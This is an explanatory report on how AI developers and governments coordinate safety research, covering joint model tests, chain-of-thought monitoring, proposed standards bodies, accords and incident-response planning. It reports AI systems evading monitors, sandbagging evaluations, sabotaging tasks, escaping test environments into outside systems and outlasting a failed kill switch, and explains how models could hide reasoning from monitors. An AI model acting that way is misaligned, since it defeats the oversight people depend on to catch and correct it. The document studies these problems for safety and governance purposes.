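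Both companies warned readers against precise comparisons. Broad comparisons also need some care, because Bowman and colleagues describe o3 and o4-mini as aligned at least as well as Claude overall, but later group o4-mini with the models that did worse on many measures. Their praise for o3 is more credible because it went against Anthropic's commercial interest.

It is less clear how much either company learned about its own models. OpenAI wrote that Anthropic's findings generally matched problems it was already working on, and that it valued the less conventional scenarios, such as those on whistleblowing. Anthropic wrote that OpenAI's results had taught it about limitations in Claude, and that testing OpenAI's models had helped it improve its own tests. Both companies described their newer models as better, but neither showed that the exchange had caused the improvement.

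### Have they repeated it?

Nicholas Carlini, one of the Anthropic researchers, hoped such tests would become regular practice. *OpenAI and Anthropic Partner on Rare Joint Safety Tests*, a news article from the week of publication, quotes him and reports that Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access to Claude shortly after the tests, alleging that OpenAI had broken its terms of service. The article is not entirely reliable, since it wrongly says the project did not study sycophancy, one of Anthropic's main subjects. But if it is right about the access, a dispute about competition was one of the first things to follow the tests.

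OpenAI and Anthropic came close to a second round of testing each other's models in 2026. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* first reported this on 21 September. According to 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a short Chinese summary of that report, the companies and their lawyers had discussed a legally binding agreement earlier in the year. Each company would have had API access only to models the other had already released, and would have promised not to keep any of the other's data.

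Accounts differ on what happened next. *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) and Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other's AI models* described the negotiations as ongoing. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) relied on a podcast's summary of the coverage, which said the companies had abandoned the deal "for unknown reasons". All of these accounts are second-hand. The word "neared" in the original headline fits a stalled deal better than an ongoing one, and neither company appears to have announced an agreement since. In November, Kumari still found that much safety testing stayed inside the companies.

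The idea itself remained popular. Ehsan reports that Musk publicly made a similar proposal and that Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft called cross-testing "the smartest safety idea in months".

### A joint paper on reading a model's reasoning

In July 2025, between the mutual tests and their publication, 41 researchers published a joint position paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025). Twenty-three of them worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta, and others came from the UK's AI Security Institute, Apollo Research, METR and several smaller organisations. Hinton and Sutskever endorsed the paper. It reports no new experiments, and the researchers wrote as individuals, not for their employers. They agreed on why people can often read a model's reasoning in its chain of thought, what might end that, and what developers should measure.

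Their main argument rests on how a Transformer, the design behind nearly all frontier models, works. A Transformer is a stack of layers, and information moves only upwards through the stack while the model works out its next token. To bring a result from the top back to the bottom, the model has to write it down as a token and read it again. A model with 100 layers can take at most about 100 steps of reasoning in a row before it writes anything, but up to 100,000 if it writes 1,000 tokens. A sufficiently hard task therefore forces some of the reasoning into writing. People can usually understand what the model writes, because it learned to write from human text.

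This gives developers a chance to catch a model planning something harmful, if the plan is complicated enough. The argument is weaker for easy tasks, where a model may think out loud only from habit. A monitor can still catch some misconduct on those tasks, but an innocent-looking chain of thought is poor evidence that the model is doing nothing wrong. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that some dangerous acts need little reasoning, and that a model might write down only the harmless part of its thinking.

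They also expected this opportunity to be fragile. If models are trained much longer on rewards for correct outcomes, their reasoning may drift away from readable English. Rewarding reasoning for looking good risks teaching a model to disguise its plans. Even training only the final answers can have some of this effect, because the same parts of the network produce both the answers and the reasoning. A new architecture might also let a model do its long reasoning internally, without writing it down.

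Korbak and colleagues asked developers to agree on standard tests of monitorability, publish the results in the documents that accompany new models, and take them into account when deciding what to train and release. They suggested that researchers could measure monitorability by asking another model how readable the reasoning is, testing how well a model solves problems without writing out its reasoning, or changing part of the reasoning to see whether the answer changes. Researchers could also plant misconduct in a simulated task and count how often a monitor catches it.

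Korbak and colleagues set no minimum score and would accept a small loss of monitorability in return for a large gain in alignment. These modest terms probably made it easier for staff of competing companies to sign, but they also meant that no company had promised to preserve any level of monitorability.

### What happened to monitorability afterwards

Researchers soon began working on the measurements. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (October 2025) provides a prompt that any generally capable language model can use to grade a chain of thought. The grades are for legibility (whether a reader can follow the reasoning) and coverage (whether the text contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer). Small research groups can afford the method, but it doesn't directly measure whether a monitor would catch a model that was trying to hide something.

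On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and disclosed that it was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could underperform in evaluations without being detected and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. The model's system card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, describes a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with previous models.

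OpenAI gives reasons not to overstate this. The evasion happened mostly in tests where people had told the model to evade. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages inside ordinary-looking reasoning, and takes this to suggest that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. It also considers Astra better aligned. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misconduct as Sol.

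That last figure could reflect worse detection as well as better behaviour if the flags depended partly on what the models wrote in their reasoning. For example, if each model misbehaved 100 times and the monitor caught 80 of Sol's acts but only 40 of Astra's, Astra would receive half as many flags without behaving any better. To rule this out, OpenAI would need to know how many of Astra's bad acts the monitor misses, which is harder to find out for a less monitorable model.

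Gizmodo pointed out that Pachocki and several other OpenAI researchers had co-written the 2025 paper that warned of this kind of loss. But OpenAI did much of what the paper recommended. It measured monitorability, published an unflattering result, and extended its monitoring to all use of Astra with tools outside the company. It also released the model, a decision the paper left to each developer.

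Astra's architecture also worried several experts. Astra is a looped Transformer, which passes information through the same layers several times before it writes a token. If the 100-layer model in the earlier example looped four times, it could take up to 400 steps without writing anything. Fortune (2026) reports that the experts feared competitors would copy the technique and take it further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning at all. They did not necessarily think it had made Astra's own reasoning harder to follow. More than a year after the 2025 paper called for common tests, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and a co-author of the paper, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.

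In November, OpenAI investigated the causes itself in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues, 2026). The researchers studied two abilities that make a model harder to monitor: solving problems without a written chain of thought and controlling what the chain of thought contains. They found that lower perplexity and some architecture changes improve the first ability, while reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase the second. Both abilities are imperfect proxies for monitorability, but the researchers expect models to become harder to monitor as they grow more capable.

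This finding complicates OpenAI's proposals for pacing, which combine perplexity as a measure of capability with evidence that models can be monitored. If lower perplexity itself weakens the monitoring of written reasoning, developers can expect that evidence to get worse as they approach the limit. That makes it more urgent to develop the successor to today's monitors that Pachocki has called for. *Suspicious Minds* (Winter, 2026) takes the firmer position that gains in capability must not reduce people's ability to scrutinise AI.

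### Tests and tools that others can use

Rivals can also cooperate without meeting, if one of them publishes a test and the others run it. In 2024, the UK's AI Security Institute released Inspect, a free software framework for this purpose. A researcher supplies a set of tasks, a procedure for attempting them and a rule for scoring the results. Inspect can then run the same evaluation on models from different companies. Petri, which Anthropic released in 2025, works much like the auditor in the mutual tests. One model creates situations and talks to the model being tested, and another scores the transcripts.

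The mutual tests show why common tools would help. Both companies used their internal tools with few changes, and some of the errors came from running one company's models in software designed for the other's. OpenAI concluded that more standardisation would make future rounds easier, and thought government institutes and independent evaluators could be especially useful in setting common standards.

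Bowman and colleagues expected closely coordinated projects to remain a small part of Anthropic's safety testing, because they take a lot of organising and require experience with unfamiliar models. They thought publishing the tests would scale better. Anthropic was already releasing its blackmail scenarios, SHADE-Arena and materials from its auditing agents for other developers and outside evaluators to use.

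It is much easier to show that such tools are available than that competitors rely on them. Anthropic ran its blackmail scenarios on OpenAI's models, which shows that the scenarios can be adapted to a rival's system, but not that OpenAI had adopted them. The mutual tests contain better evidence that developers use public research. OpenAI based its jailbreak test on StrongREJECT, a published benchmark, and its test for leaked passwords on published work by Toyer and colleagues. But OpenAI selected 60 questions for the jailbreak test to match its own policies, so another company that reported a StrongREJECT score may not have run the same test.

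Apollo Research helped OpenAI design the scheming scenarios, its head helped arrange the mutual tests, and it later tested Claude Opus 4.6. Developers can also share methods through an evaluator that works with several of them, without any of them handing its tests to a competitor. However, what the evaluator learns at one company may be confidential, which limits how much it can pass on.

### What made the cooperation possible

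The successful projects required little from the companies. In the mutual tests, neither side handed over a model's parameters or an unreleased system. OpenAI found the tests fairly straightforward to run, although Anthropic's remark about the organising they required suggests the effort was not trivial. The position paper required no access to anyone's models.

The companies also had little to lose commercially. OpenAI had launched GPT-5 by the time the findings came out, so the harshest criticism concerned models it was already replacing. Customers had been using all the models for some time, and the companies exchanged results before publication to avoid serious misunderstandings. Publishing together may also have helped, since each company had a reason to be fair when the other was about to publish findings on its models. This is a guess about their motives, because neither company has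 explained in detail why it agreed.

Several of the same people took part in both projects. Wojciech Zaremba of OpenAI and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo helped arrange the mutual tests and co-wrote the position paper. Ethan Perez of Anthropic co-wrote both Anthropic's report and the position paper, and Samuel Bowman, who led the report, endorsed the position paper. Tomek Korbak, first author of the position paper while at the UK institute, later worked at OpenAI and contributed to its study of what weakens monitorability. People who know and trust one another can presumably settle practical questions faster than two legal departments can. But the projects took place within weeks of each other, so the contacts may have resulted from the cooperation as much as they caused it.

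If the companies did abandon the deal they were negotiating in 2026, it is the best evidence that low cost and limited scope are not enough to get rivals to work together. The proposed deal was as narrow as the one they had already carried out, covering only released models through an API, and it added a promise not to keep data. The lawyers may have raised new objections, the earlier dispute over access may have done lasting damage, or the rivalry may have become more intense. Anyone trying to arrange a third attempt would learn more from an account of why those talks stalled than from another success, but companies rarely publish reports on projects they decided not to do.

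## Who could coordinate the research across companies and governments?

A coordinator of research across rival companies would have five main jobs: choosing the questions, dividing the work, arranging access to models, having other teams replicate the results, and circulating incident reports. In the hypothetical study of scalable oversight, in which a weaker model helps programmers find hidden flaws, the coordinator would have to decide that this question comes before others, persuade a university to prepare the flawed programs, get each developer to lend a model, find a second team to repeat the scoring, and warn every partner if a model escapes one partner's test environment.

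A coordinator needs more power for some jobs than for others. Scientists have already chosen questions twice in Singapore, and they needed little more than a draft and a conference. Dividing the work takes money, authority or a great deal of trust, because the coordinator has to get a company to take on a topic it would not have picked or leave one to a competitor. Access depends on the developers' consent unless a law requires it. Other teams can replicate a result only if they have that access and enough skilled staff. Companies will report embarrassing incidents only through a channel they trust or can't avoid.

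### Warnings between members of the Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum is the oldest of the industry's own bodies. Four companies founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. In March 2025 its members signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities in their models and safeguards, threats such as attempted break-ins, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm.

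Several members have since had the same kind of accident. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, counts four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and got into other organisations' systems, and mentions testing incidents at Meta and OpenAI in which models also got out. If a company tells the others that its test environments leak, they can check theirs the same day. Outsiders can't judge how well the Forum's agreement worked in these cases, because the members exchange such information confidentially.

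The Frontier Model Forum circulates incident reports among its members and chooses some questions for outside researchers through the AI Safety Fund. It can't tell its members what to study, and a developer that hasn't joined has no right to receive its incident reports.

### The proposed Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a more powerful body, which they provisionally call the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). OpenAI publicly confirmed the work on 15 September, as The Straits Times reported. Most details come from unnamed sources in The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (24 September 2026).

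SAFA does not appear to have launched, although a news aggregator wrote in October that it had. The Information reported that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. They were still discussing who should run it and had not yet formally approached some of the people on their list. None of the three companies appears to have announced a launch since. On 30 November, OpenAI's leaders were still asking developers to set common standards, which they would have had less reason to do if a body for that purpose already existed.

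According to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*, SAFA would write guidelines for reporting safety and security incidents, define what the companies' voluntary commitments mean in practice, decide what qualifications an independent auditor needs, and support outside organisations that test models before release. These functions cover incident reports and, in part, access and replication, but not choosing research questions or dividing them up. A standards body still influences research indirectly. If SAFA wrote a rule on monitorability, for example, every developer would have to work on measuring it.

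The planners disagree about whether SAFA should test models itself. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already does some testing, but some members of the working group think it lacks the resources to test frontier models thoroughly and want SAFA to run its own evaluations too. 李 (2026), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, writes that the planners have not settled how SAFA and CAISI would divide the work or avoid duplicating it. More testing would be useful, and so would some duplication, because a second team could replicate the first team's results. But the companies that set SAFA up would presumably also fund it, so its verdicts on their models would carry less weight than a government agency's. SAFA would have less of a conflict of interest if it only certified testers and did not test models itself.

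Even then, SAFA would draw on a small group of people. Its possible scientific advisers include Beth Barnes, who founded and runs METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. METR tests OpenAI's models. If Barnes advised SAFA while still running METR, she would be advising on the qualifications METR has to meet. Few people may know the subject as well, but SAFA would at least need rules about who steps aside from which decisions.

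SAFA's scope is also in dispute. 李 reports that the planners do not expect to include Meta or the many developers of open-weight models in the first round of assessments, but that SAFA's standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. SAFA would set the benchmarks for judging capability. Some people in the industry fear that this would create a barrier to entry and give open-weight developers little say in the rules. A small company whose model passed SAFA's threshold might have to pay for an audit under rules that three much larger competitors wrote. SAFA could reduce this problem by giving such companies votes before their models reach the threshold.

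Meta may not want a vote. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards and thinks each company should be responsible for its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026).

The planners of the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes rules for American brokers, inspects them, and can fine or expel them. Most brokers who deal with the public have to belong to FINRA, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. SAFA would begin with neither compulsory membership nor government supervision, so a company that disliked a ruling could presumably leave. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, also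 notes that nobody has set out SAFA's enforcement powers.

The three companies originally wanted federal oversight. The White House drafted an executive order for a public-private body, but the plan stalled after Zuckerberg and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, publicly opposed new AI rules. The White House then told the three to reach an agreement within the industry before the government got involved. They are trying to do so without knowing how far competition law allows rivals to cooperate. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted that another body would solve the problem, and thought that companies and policymakers sometimes set up institutions mainly to respond to public worry.

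### Government institutes and their joint tests

CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department and began as the US AI Safety Institute. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements to give it access to major new models before and after release. It can therefore run the same test on both companies' unreleased models and compare the results, which neither company can do itself.

The US government's review of frontier models relies on the companies' goodwill. President Trump signed an order for the review in June 2026, but Fortune (2026) describes the arrangement as a voluntary collaboration. Trump had cancelled a signing ceremony in May because he disliked the text and did not want to endanger the American lead over China. PPC Land reported that the signed order gives the government 30 days to examine a model, down from 90 in the earlier draft. In 30 days an agency could run tests it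 had prepared in advance, but it would struggle to repeat a study of how training had changed a model's behaviour, which might need several versions of the model and weeks of computing. The order also includes a clearinghouse for AI cybersecurity, which could help circulate incident reports.

The international network of government AI institutes comes closest to replicating results routinely. In its first joint test, in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes examined Meta's Llama 3.1. Members later ran joint tests in several languages and on AI agents. When separate institutes run the same test and get different scores, they can find out how much of a score reflects the model and how much reflects the test setup.

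Llama 3.1 is an open-weight model, so the institutes could test it without asking Meta. For closed models, each institute has to negotiate its own access, because the network has no right to see any company's systems. The governments and companies that signed the Paris Call in November recognised that the network could help make evaluation methods and results more comparable, and more accessible to countries in different regions, but the developers did not agree to give the network their models.

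China is not a member of the network, although some Chinese companies are thinking about the same problems. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, November 2026) was published for the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation. Its contributors included people from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and MiniMax, as well as from the British Standards Institution. It uses public information to assess how well 24 countries had prepared for the risks of frontier AI. Most did fairly well on institutions and worse on technical evaluation and verification. Fewer than 30% of the countries (at most seven) had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

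Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh want countries to coordinate model evaluations so that others can compare and review the results, and to help other companies and regions learn from each incident. The signatories of the Paris Call want something very similar. Political obstacles between the United States and China may well prevent a common institution, but each group could still publish tests in a form that the other could run.

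### What the companies promised in Washington and Paris

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six executives representing Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Musk's AI company signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Under the accord, each company should have four layers of oversight: internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, a team that checks whether those controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator who checks them again, and an independent board committee that receives the reports and makes sure problems get fixed.

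Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. Several executives attended the meeting but did not sign, including Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. On enforcement, the signatories only left open the possibility that the measures might one day become law.

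The accord became somewhat more concrete on 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force and set deadlines (CNA, 2026). Each company agreed that by 31 December 2026 it would form its internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce how it will introduce its internal controls. By 31 January 2027 the companies should have minimum standards for those controls, and they aim for a board committee to have met to review compliance. The deadline for hiring auditors is therefore a month before the deadline for the standards they will check.

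An auditor can begin without a standard, but the results may mean little. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the signatories did not set up a common auditor or choose a single testing method. One company's auditor might confirm that a monitoring system exists and that staff answer its alerts. Another's might plant 500 acts of misconduct and count how many the system catches. Both could report that the controls work as intended, and nobody could tell from the reports which company was safer.

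The accord's most useful promise for coordination is probably that the companies will meet regularly to set standards and best practices. Meta would take part, although it is not helping to plan SAFA, and Zuckerberg called the accord a starting point for industry-wide standards. This is hard to reconcile with his opposition to coordination earlier in September. He may object less to agreeing on standards than to letting three of his competitors write them.

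The Paris Call of 9 November includes governments other than that of the United States. The official text on Government.nl lists nine states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, Norway, the Netherlands, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom) and nine companies (Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia). Early press reports give six countries and ten companies. Some governments probably signed later, since the declaration remains open to new endorsements, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Later signing doesn't explain why the Japanese company Sakana AI appears in an early press report but not in the Dutch government's list.

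The developers made one fairly definite commitment, to have mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, including during training and internal use. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that on 20 September an automated kill switch failed and a model kept running for more than two hours until engineers stopped it by hand. A company with a switch like that could still say it had kept its commitment, so a stronger commitment would include a time limit for shutdown and regular tests of the switch.

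Their other commitments are weaker. They will support independent evaluation where it is "appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and consistent with existing arrangements, which lets a company continue much as before. The signatories recognise the value of classifying incidents in the same way and sharing information about them quickly, including between AI companies, but they agreed only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

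CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the Paris Call lacks enforcement power. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, adds that it contains no shared limits on risk. These criticisms are fair, because the signatories have not agreed on a level of danger at which they would all stop, and it is unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments they did make. The Call may still do some good if the signatories build the shared repository of test methods they promised, because researchers could use it even if no one enforced the other clauses.

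Neither agreement covers the whole industry. Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed both. Google, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's company signed only the Washington agreement, and Microsoft and Mistral signed only the Paris one. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the Paris discussions, but neither the United States nor China signed.

King Charles III launched another voluntary text, the Dumfries House Principles for AI, on 4 December in front of executives from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others. According to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026), the principles include shared responsibility between developers and deployers for foreseeable harms, but their backers did not design them to shape future regulation. The British government, more ambitiously, plans to use its presidency of the G20 group of large economies to assemble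 a coalition of countries willing to regulate AI. The Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, planned to present his ideas at a G20 meeting in Florida later that month.

### Outside evaluators at OpenAI and Anthropic

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer and can see much of what the developer's own researchers see. In November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations to start such work. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each will do.

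Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. It will have access to selected models, some of them unreleased, along with training data, records of behaviour that the monitors flagged, and records of how staff responded. The records of staff responses are especially valuable because a monitor can catch nearly everything and still be ineffective if staff routinely dismiss its alerts, which an evaluator who saw only the model would not discover.

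METR will carry out one assessment of alignment and one of monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire, an interpretability company, will analyse models during training to help with debugging and alignment. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Of the three, Transluce's work is closest to replication because it checks whether OpenAI's evidence supports OpenAI's conclusions.

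Each organisation gets the access its evaluation needs, which can include source code, saved versions of a model from different points in training, monitoring systems, and conversations with the engineers responsible. This is far more than the API access OpenAI and Anthropic used to test each other's models in 2025. But an evaluator who wants to investigate an unexpected finding may have to ask for more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

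OpenAI says that public reports based on the assessments will follow. Goodfire will publish what it discovers, although its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. ITPro does not report whether OpenAI can edit or delay publications, which could matter as much as the access. If METR found that the monitors miss 40% of planted sabotage and worked out how a model evades them, OpenAI would have a good reason to keep the evasion method secret, since a future model could learn it from published text. It would have no comparable reason to withhold the 40% figure. A good agreement would distinguish between these two kinds of findings in advance and let the evaluator say publicly when it disagrees with the company about a deletion.

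Anthropic made a broader promise earlier, on 12 September, when Amodei committed the company to giving third-party evaluators permanent access like an employee's, whatever its rivals did. Anthropic does not appear to have followed this with a list of evaluators and tasks like OpenAI's. If it has not, outsiders have less to check Anthropic's pledge against than OpenAI's, even though Anthropic's is stronger. The White House accord gives both companies until 31 December to hire an external auditor, but Anthropic could meet that deadline while doing much less than it promised in September.

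Evaluators could also help coordinate research between companies, because the same few organisations work for several of them. Their contracts would have to let them share findings. For instance, a developer could let METR tell other developers about a flaw it found in a common testing method, without naming the company involved.

### Who does which job

The table shows the jobs that each body or agreement covers as of early December 2026.

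| Body or agreement | Members | Powers | Jobs done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Founders Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI; later Amazon and Meta | None over what members study; manages a research fund | Circulates warnings among members; chooses some questions for outsiders |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning it; membership rules undecided | None yet; enforcement undecided | None yet; would write rules for incident reports and certify auditors, and might run tests |
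| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | US government agency | Tests models that companies offer voluntarily | Arranges access for itself; can replicate some results |
| International network of institutes | Ten government members, without China | None over developers | Replicates through joint tests; issues guidance |
| White House Accord | Six companies and the US government | Voluntary, with dates in December and January | Each company arranges access for its own auditor; companies discuss standards |
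| Paris Call | Nine states and nine companies | Voluntary | Promises a shared evaluation framework and repository; explores sharing of incidents |
| OpenAI's outside evaluators | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire | Access that OpenAI grants by agreement | Have access; check some of OpenAI's evidence |

None of them divides research among the developers. Funders come closest. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, can give one grant for debate between models and another for learning theory. But a funder with £27 million has no influence over how a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars assigns its staff.

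Dividing the work is difficult because it makes companies dependent on one another. If Anthropic left the study of hidden reasoning in looped models to OpenAI, for example, it would need OpenAI to do the work well, finish in time and share all the results. Anthropic would be taking a serious risk unless it could check on progress. A sensible company would keep a small team on the subject, and if every company did this on every subject, dividing the work would save little.

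A coordinator could start with topics where the companies already duplicate work and have little to lose by cooperating, such as building test environments that a model can't escape from. To find these topics, it would first need to know what each company is working on. A government institute is probably best placed to collect this information, because companies may tell it things they wouldn't tell a rival. It could then tell them all that six teams are building the same benchmark, for example, without naming the teams. CAISI could do this for the American developers if it had the staff. The international network has a wider reach, but companies might be less willing to share their plans with ten governments than with one.

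### When prevention fails

Most of these arrangements aim to prevent accidents. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that developers and governments have neglected to plan how they would respond together when prevention fails. Safety policies typically contain triggers for action inside one company, such as a capability threshold that requires stronger safeguards. They rarely cover an accident that spreads from one organisation to another, partly because a company that prepares for emergencies bears the whole cost while everybody shares the benefit.

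Mengesha looks at how other fields coordinate. The International Atomic Energy Agency provides standard terms for classifying nuclear accidents, so foreign experts immediately understand how serious one is. The International Health Regulations require states to report certain outbreaks within a fixed time. American infrastructure sectors such as energy each have a lead agency that regularly brings operators together. The common elements are advance commitments to notify others, compatible procedures, and a standing forum.

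By this test, AI developers have begun to establish places to meet. The Forum exists, and the accord's signatories have promised to keep meeting. They have done much less about procedures. There is no common scale for the severity of an AI incident, which already makes reported counts hard to compare. California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI in November, claims that 80 incidents there showed a loss of control. According to Fladgate, Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. Both figures could be right, because one person may count only successful break-ins while another counts every time an agent ignored a restriction.

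Advance commitments to notify competitors are also limited outside the Forum's agreement. ITPro has reported that misconfigurations at one testing firm, Irregular, led to incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. When several companies use the same contractor, one mistake can affect all of them, and the first company to notice can help the others by warning them. The companies need to agree to share such warnings in advance, because once one of them finds a problem, its lawyers may advise it to say nothing.

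Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry, in which a public authority would keep a collection of possible emergencies chosen by an independent panel. Developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan saying what would make them act, what they would do, and what resources they had set aside. The authority would compare the plans, look for gaps, and update the scenarios after drills and real incidents.

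One of Mengesha's scenarios is a model that copies itself to outside computers but fails to improve itself, so nobody is sure how dangerous it is. A developer might plan to ask cloud companies to shut down every copy within an hour. A cloud company might plan to act only when it receives a technical signature that identifies the model, which the developer has never thought to prepare. Each plan looks reasonable alone, so the mismatch would appear only when somebody read them together. Finding it would also give researchers the well-defined problem of how to recognise a copy of a model from its activity on a server.

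Companies could also be more willing to act if they knew one another's plans. In experiments based on climate change, players contribute to a common fund to avoid a disaster. Mengesha notes that cooperation collapses when players don't know how much is enough, even if they all want to cooperate. Developers are in a similar position. Suppose a company would pause after a serious incident only if it expected its four main rivals to do the same. If it thinks each is 70% likely to pause, independently of the others, the chance that all four will is about 24%. If published plans raised its confidence in each to 90%, the chance would rise to about 66%.

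This helps only if the plans are believable. Mengesha suggests that companies post a bond that they forfeit if they fail to act as promised, or that governments reward good plans with computing power or public contracts. Companies have reasons to resist, since a precise plan limits their freedom in a crisis and weakens their position in negotiations, and a badly chosen trigger could cause an expensive false alarm. Access to the plans would also have to be limited, because attackers would want to know exactly what makes a cloud company cut off its customers. The signatories in Washington and Paris have not yet agreed to anything this specific.

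Conditional plans also don't always make people safer. Mengesha points out that Anthropic's policy allowed it to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold without them. The policy was transparent, and rivals could predict what Anthropic would do. But if all the developers filed plans like that, the first company to cut its safeguards would allow the others to lower theirs.

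## Why do competitors share some safety research and withhold the rest?

When a developer lowers its safeguards because a rival has, its best choice depends on what others do. The same is true when it decides whether to publish safety research. An example with two developers and illustrative numbers shows how both can end up keeping useful results secret.

Suppose two developers have each found a method that makes accidents less likely. If one publishes its method, both become safer, which is worth 1 unit to each. But the method also helps the rival build better products, which moves 3 units of commercial lead from the publisher to the rival. A developer that publishes alone therefore loses 2 units (1 − 3), while its rival gains 4 (1 + 3). If both publish, the changes in lead cancel out and each gains 2 units from the methods. If neither publishes, both get 0.

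| | Rival publishes | Rival withholds |
|---|---|---|
| Developer publishes | Each gains 2 | Developer loses 2, rival gains 4 |
| Developer withholds | Developer gains 4, rival loses 2 | Each gets 0 |

If the rival publishes, the developer gets 4 units by withholding and 2 by publishing. If the rival withholds, the developer gets 0 by withholding and loses 2 by publishing. Withholding is better by 2 units in both cases, so both companies withhold and get nothing, although each would gain 2 if both published. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it can arise even if neither company is malicious or doubts that the methods work.

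The result depends on how much of its lead a developer loses by publishing. If each developer lost less than 1 unit, each would gain by publishing, regardless of what its rival did. This may be why companies release test software more readily than training methods. A company can also reduce the loss by waiting until a method is no longer new, or by leaving out the details that would most help a competitor's products.

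### Repeated dealings

Rivals that expect to meet again have another reason to publish. Suppose each developer publishes a new method every round for as long as the other does, and stops for good after the first refusal. Let δ be the probability that there will be another round. Publishing every time is then worth

2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2/(1 − δ).

A developer that withholds its research gains 4 once and nothing afterwards. Publishing is worth 2/(1 − δ), where δ is the discount factor, so it is better than withholding if δ is above 1/2. If publishing reduced the developer's lead by 2 units instead of 3, δ would only have to be above 1/3.

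Reciprocal sharing works only if each company can tell when the other is withholding research, and a company can't retaliate over a method it has never heard of. Both must also expect the rivalry to last. If they think one of them will soon pull ahead for good, which may be most likely when AI research is moving fastest, they have little reason to keep cooperating.

The companies could avoid part of the problem by exchanging methods through a go-between, such as a government institute, that releases both methods or neither. Neither company could then publish alone, so each would be choosing between 2 and 0. The go-between would have to check that both methods were worth having, since a company could otherwise submit something useless.

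### The danger of knowing a rival's capabilities

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a different kind of sharing, in which teams learn how capable their rivals are. In the model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of succeeding and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

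A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The larger µ is, the more the race depends on capability and the less a team can gain by reducing safety. Each team chooses the safety level that is best for it given the others' choices.

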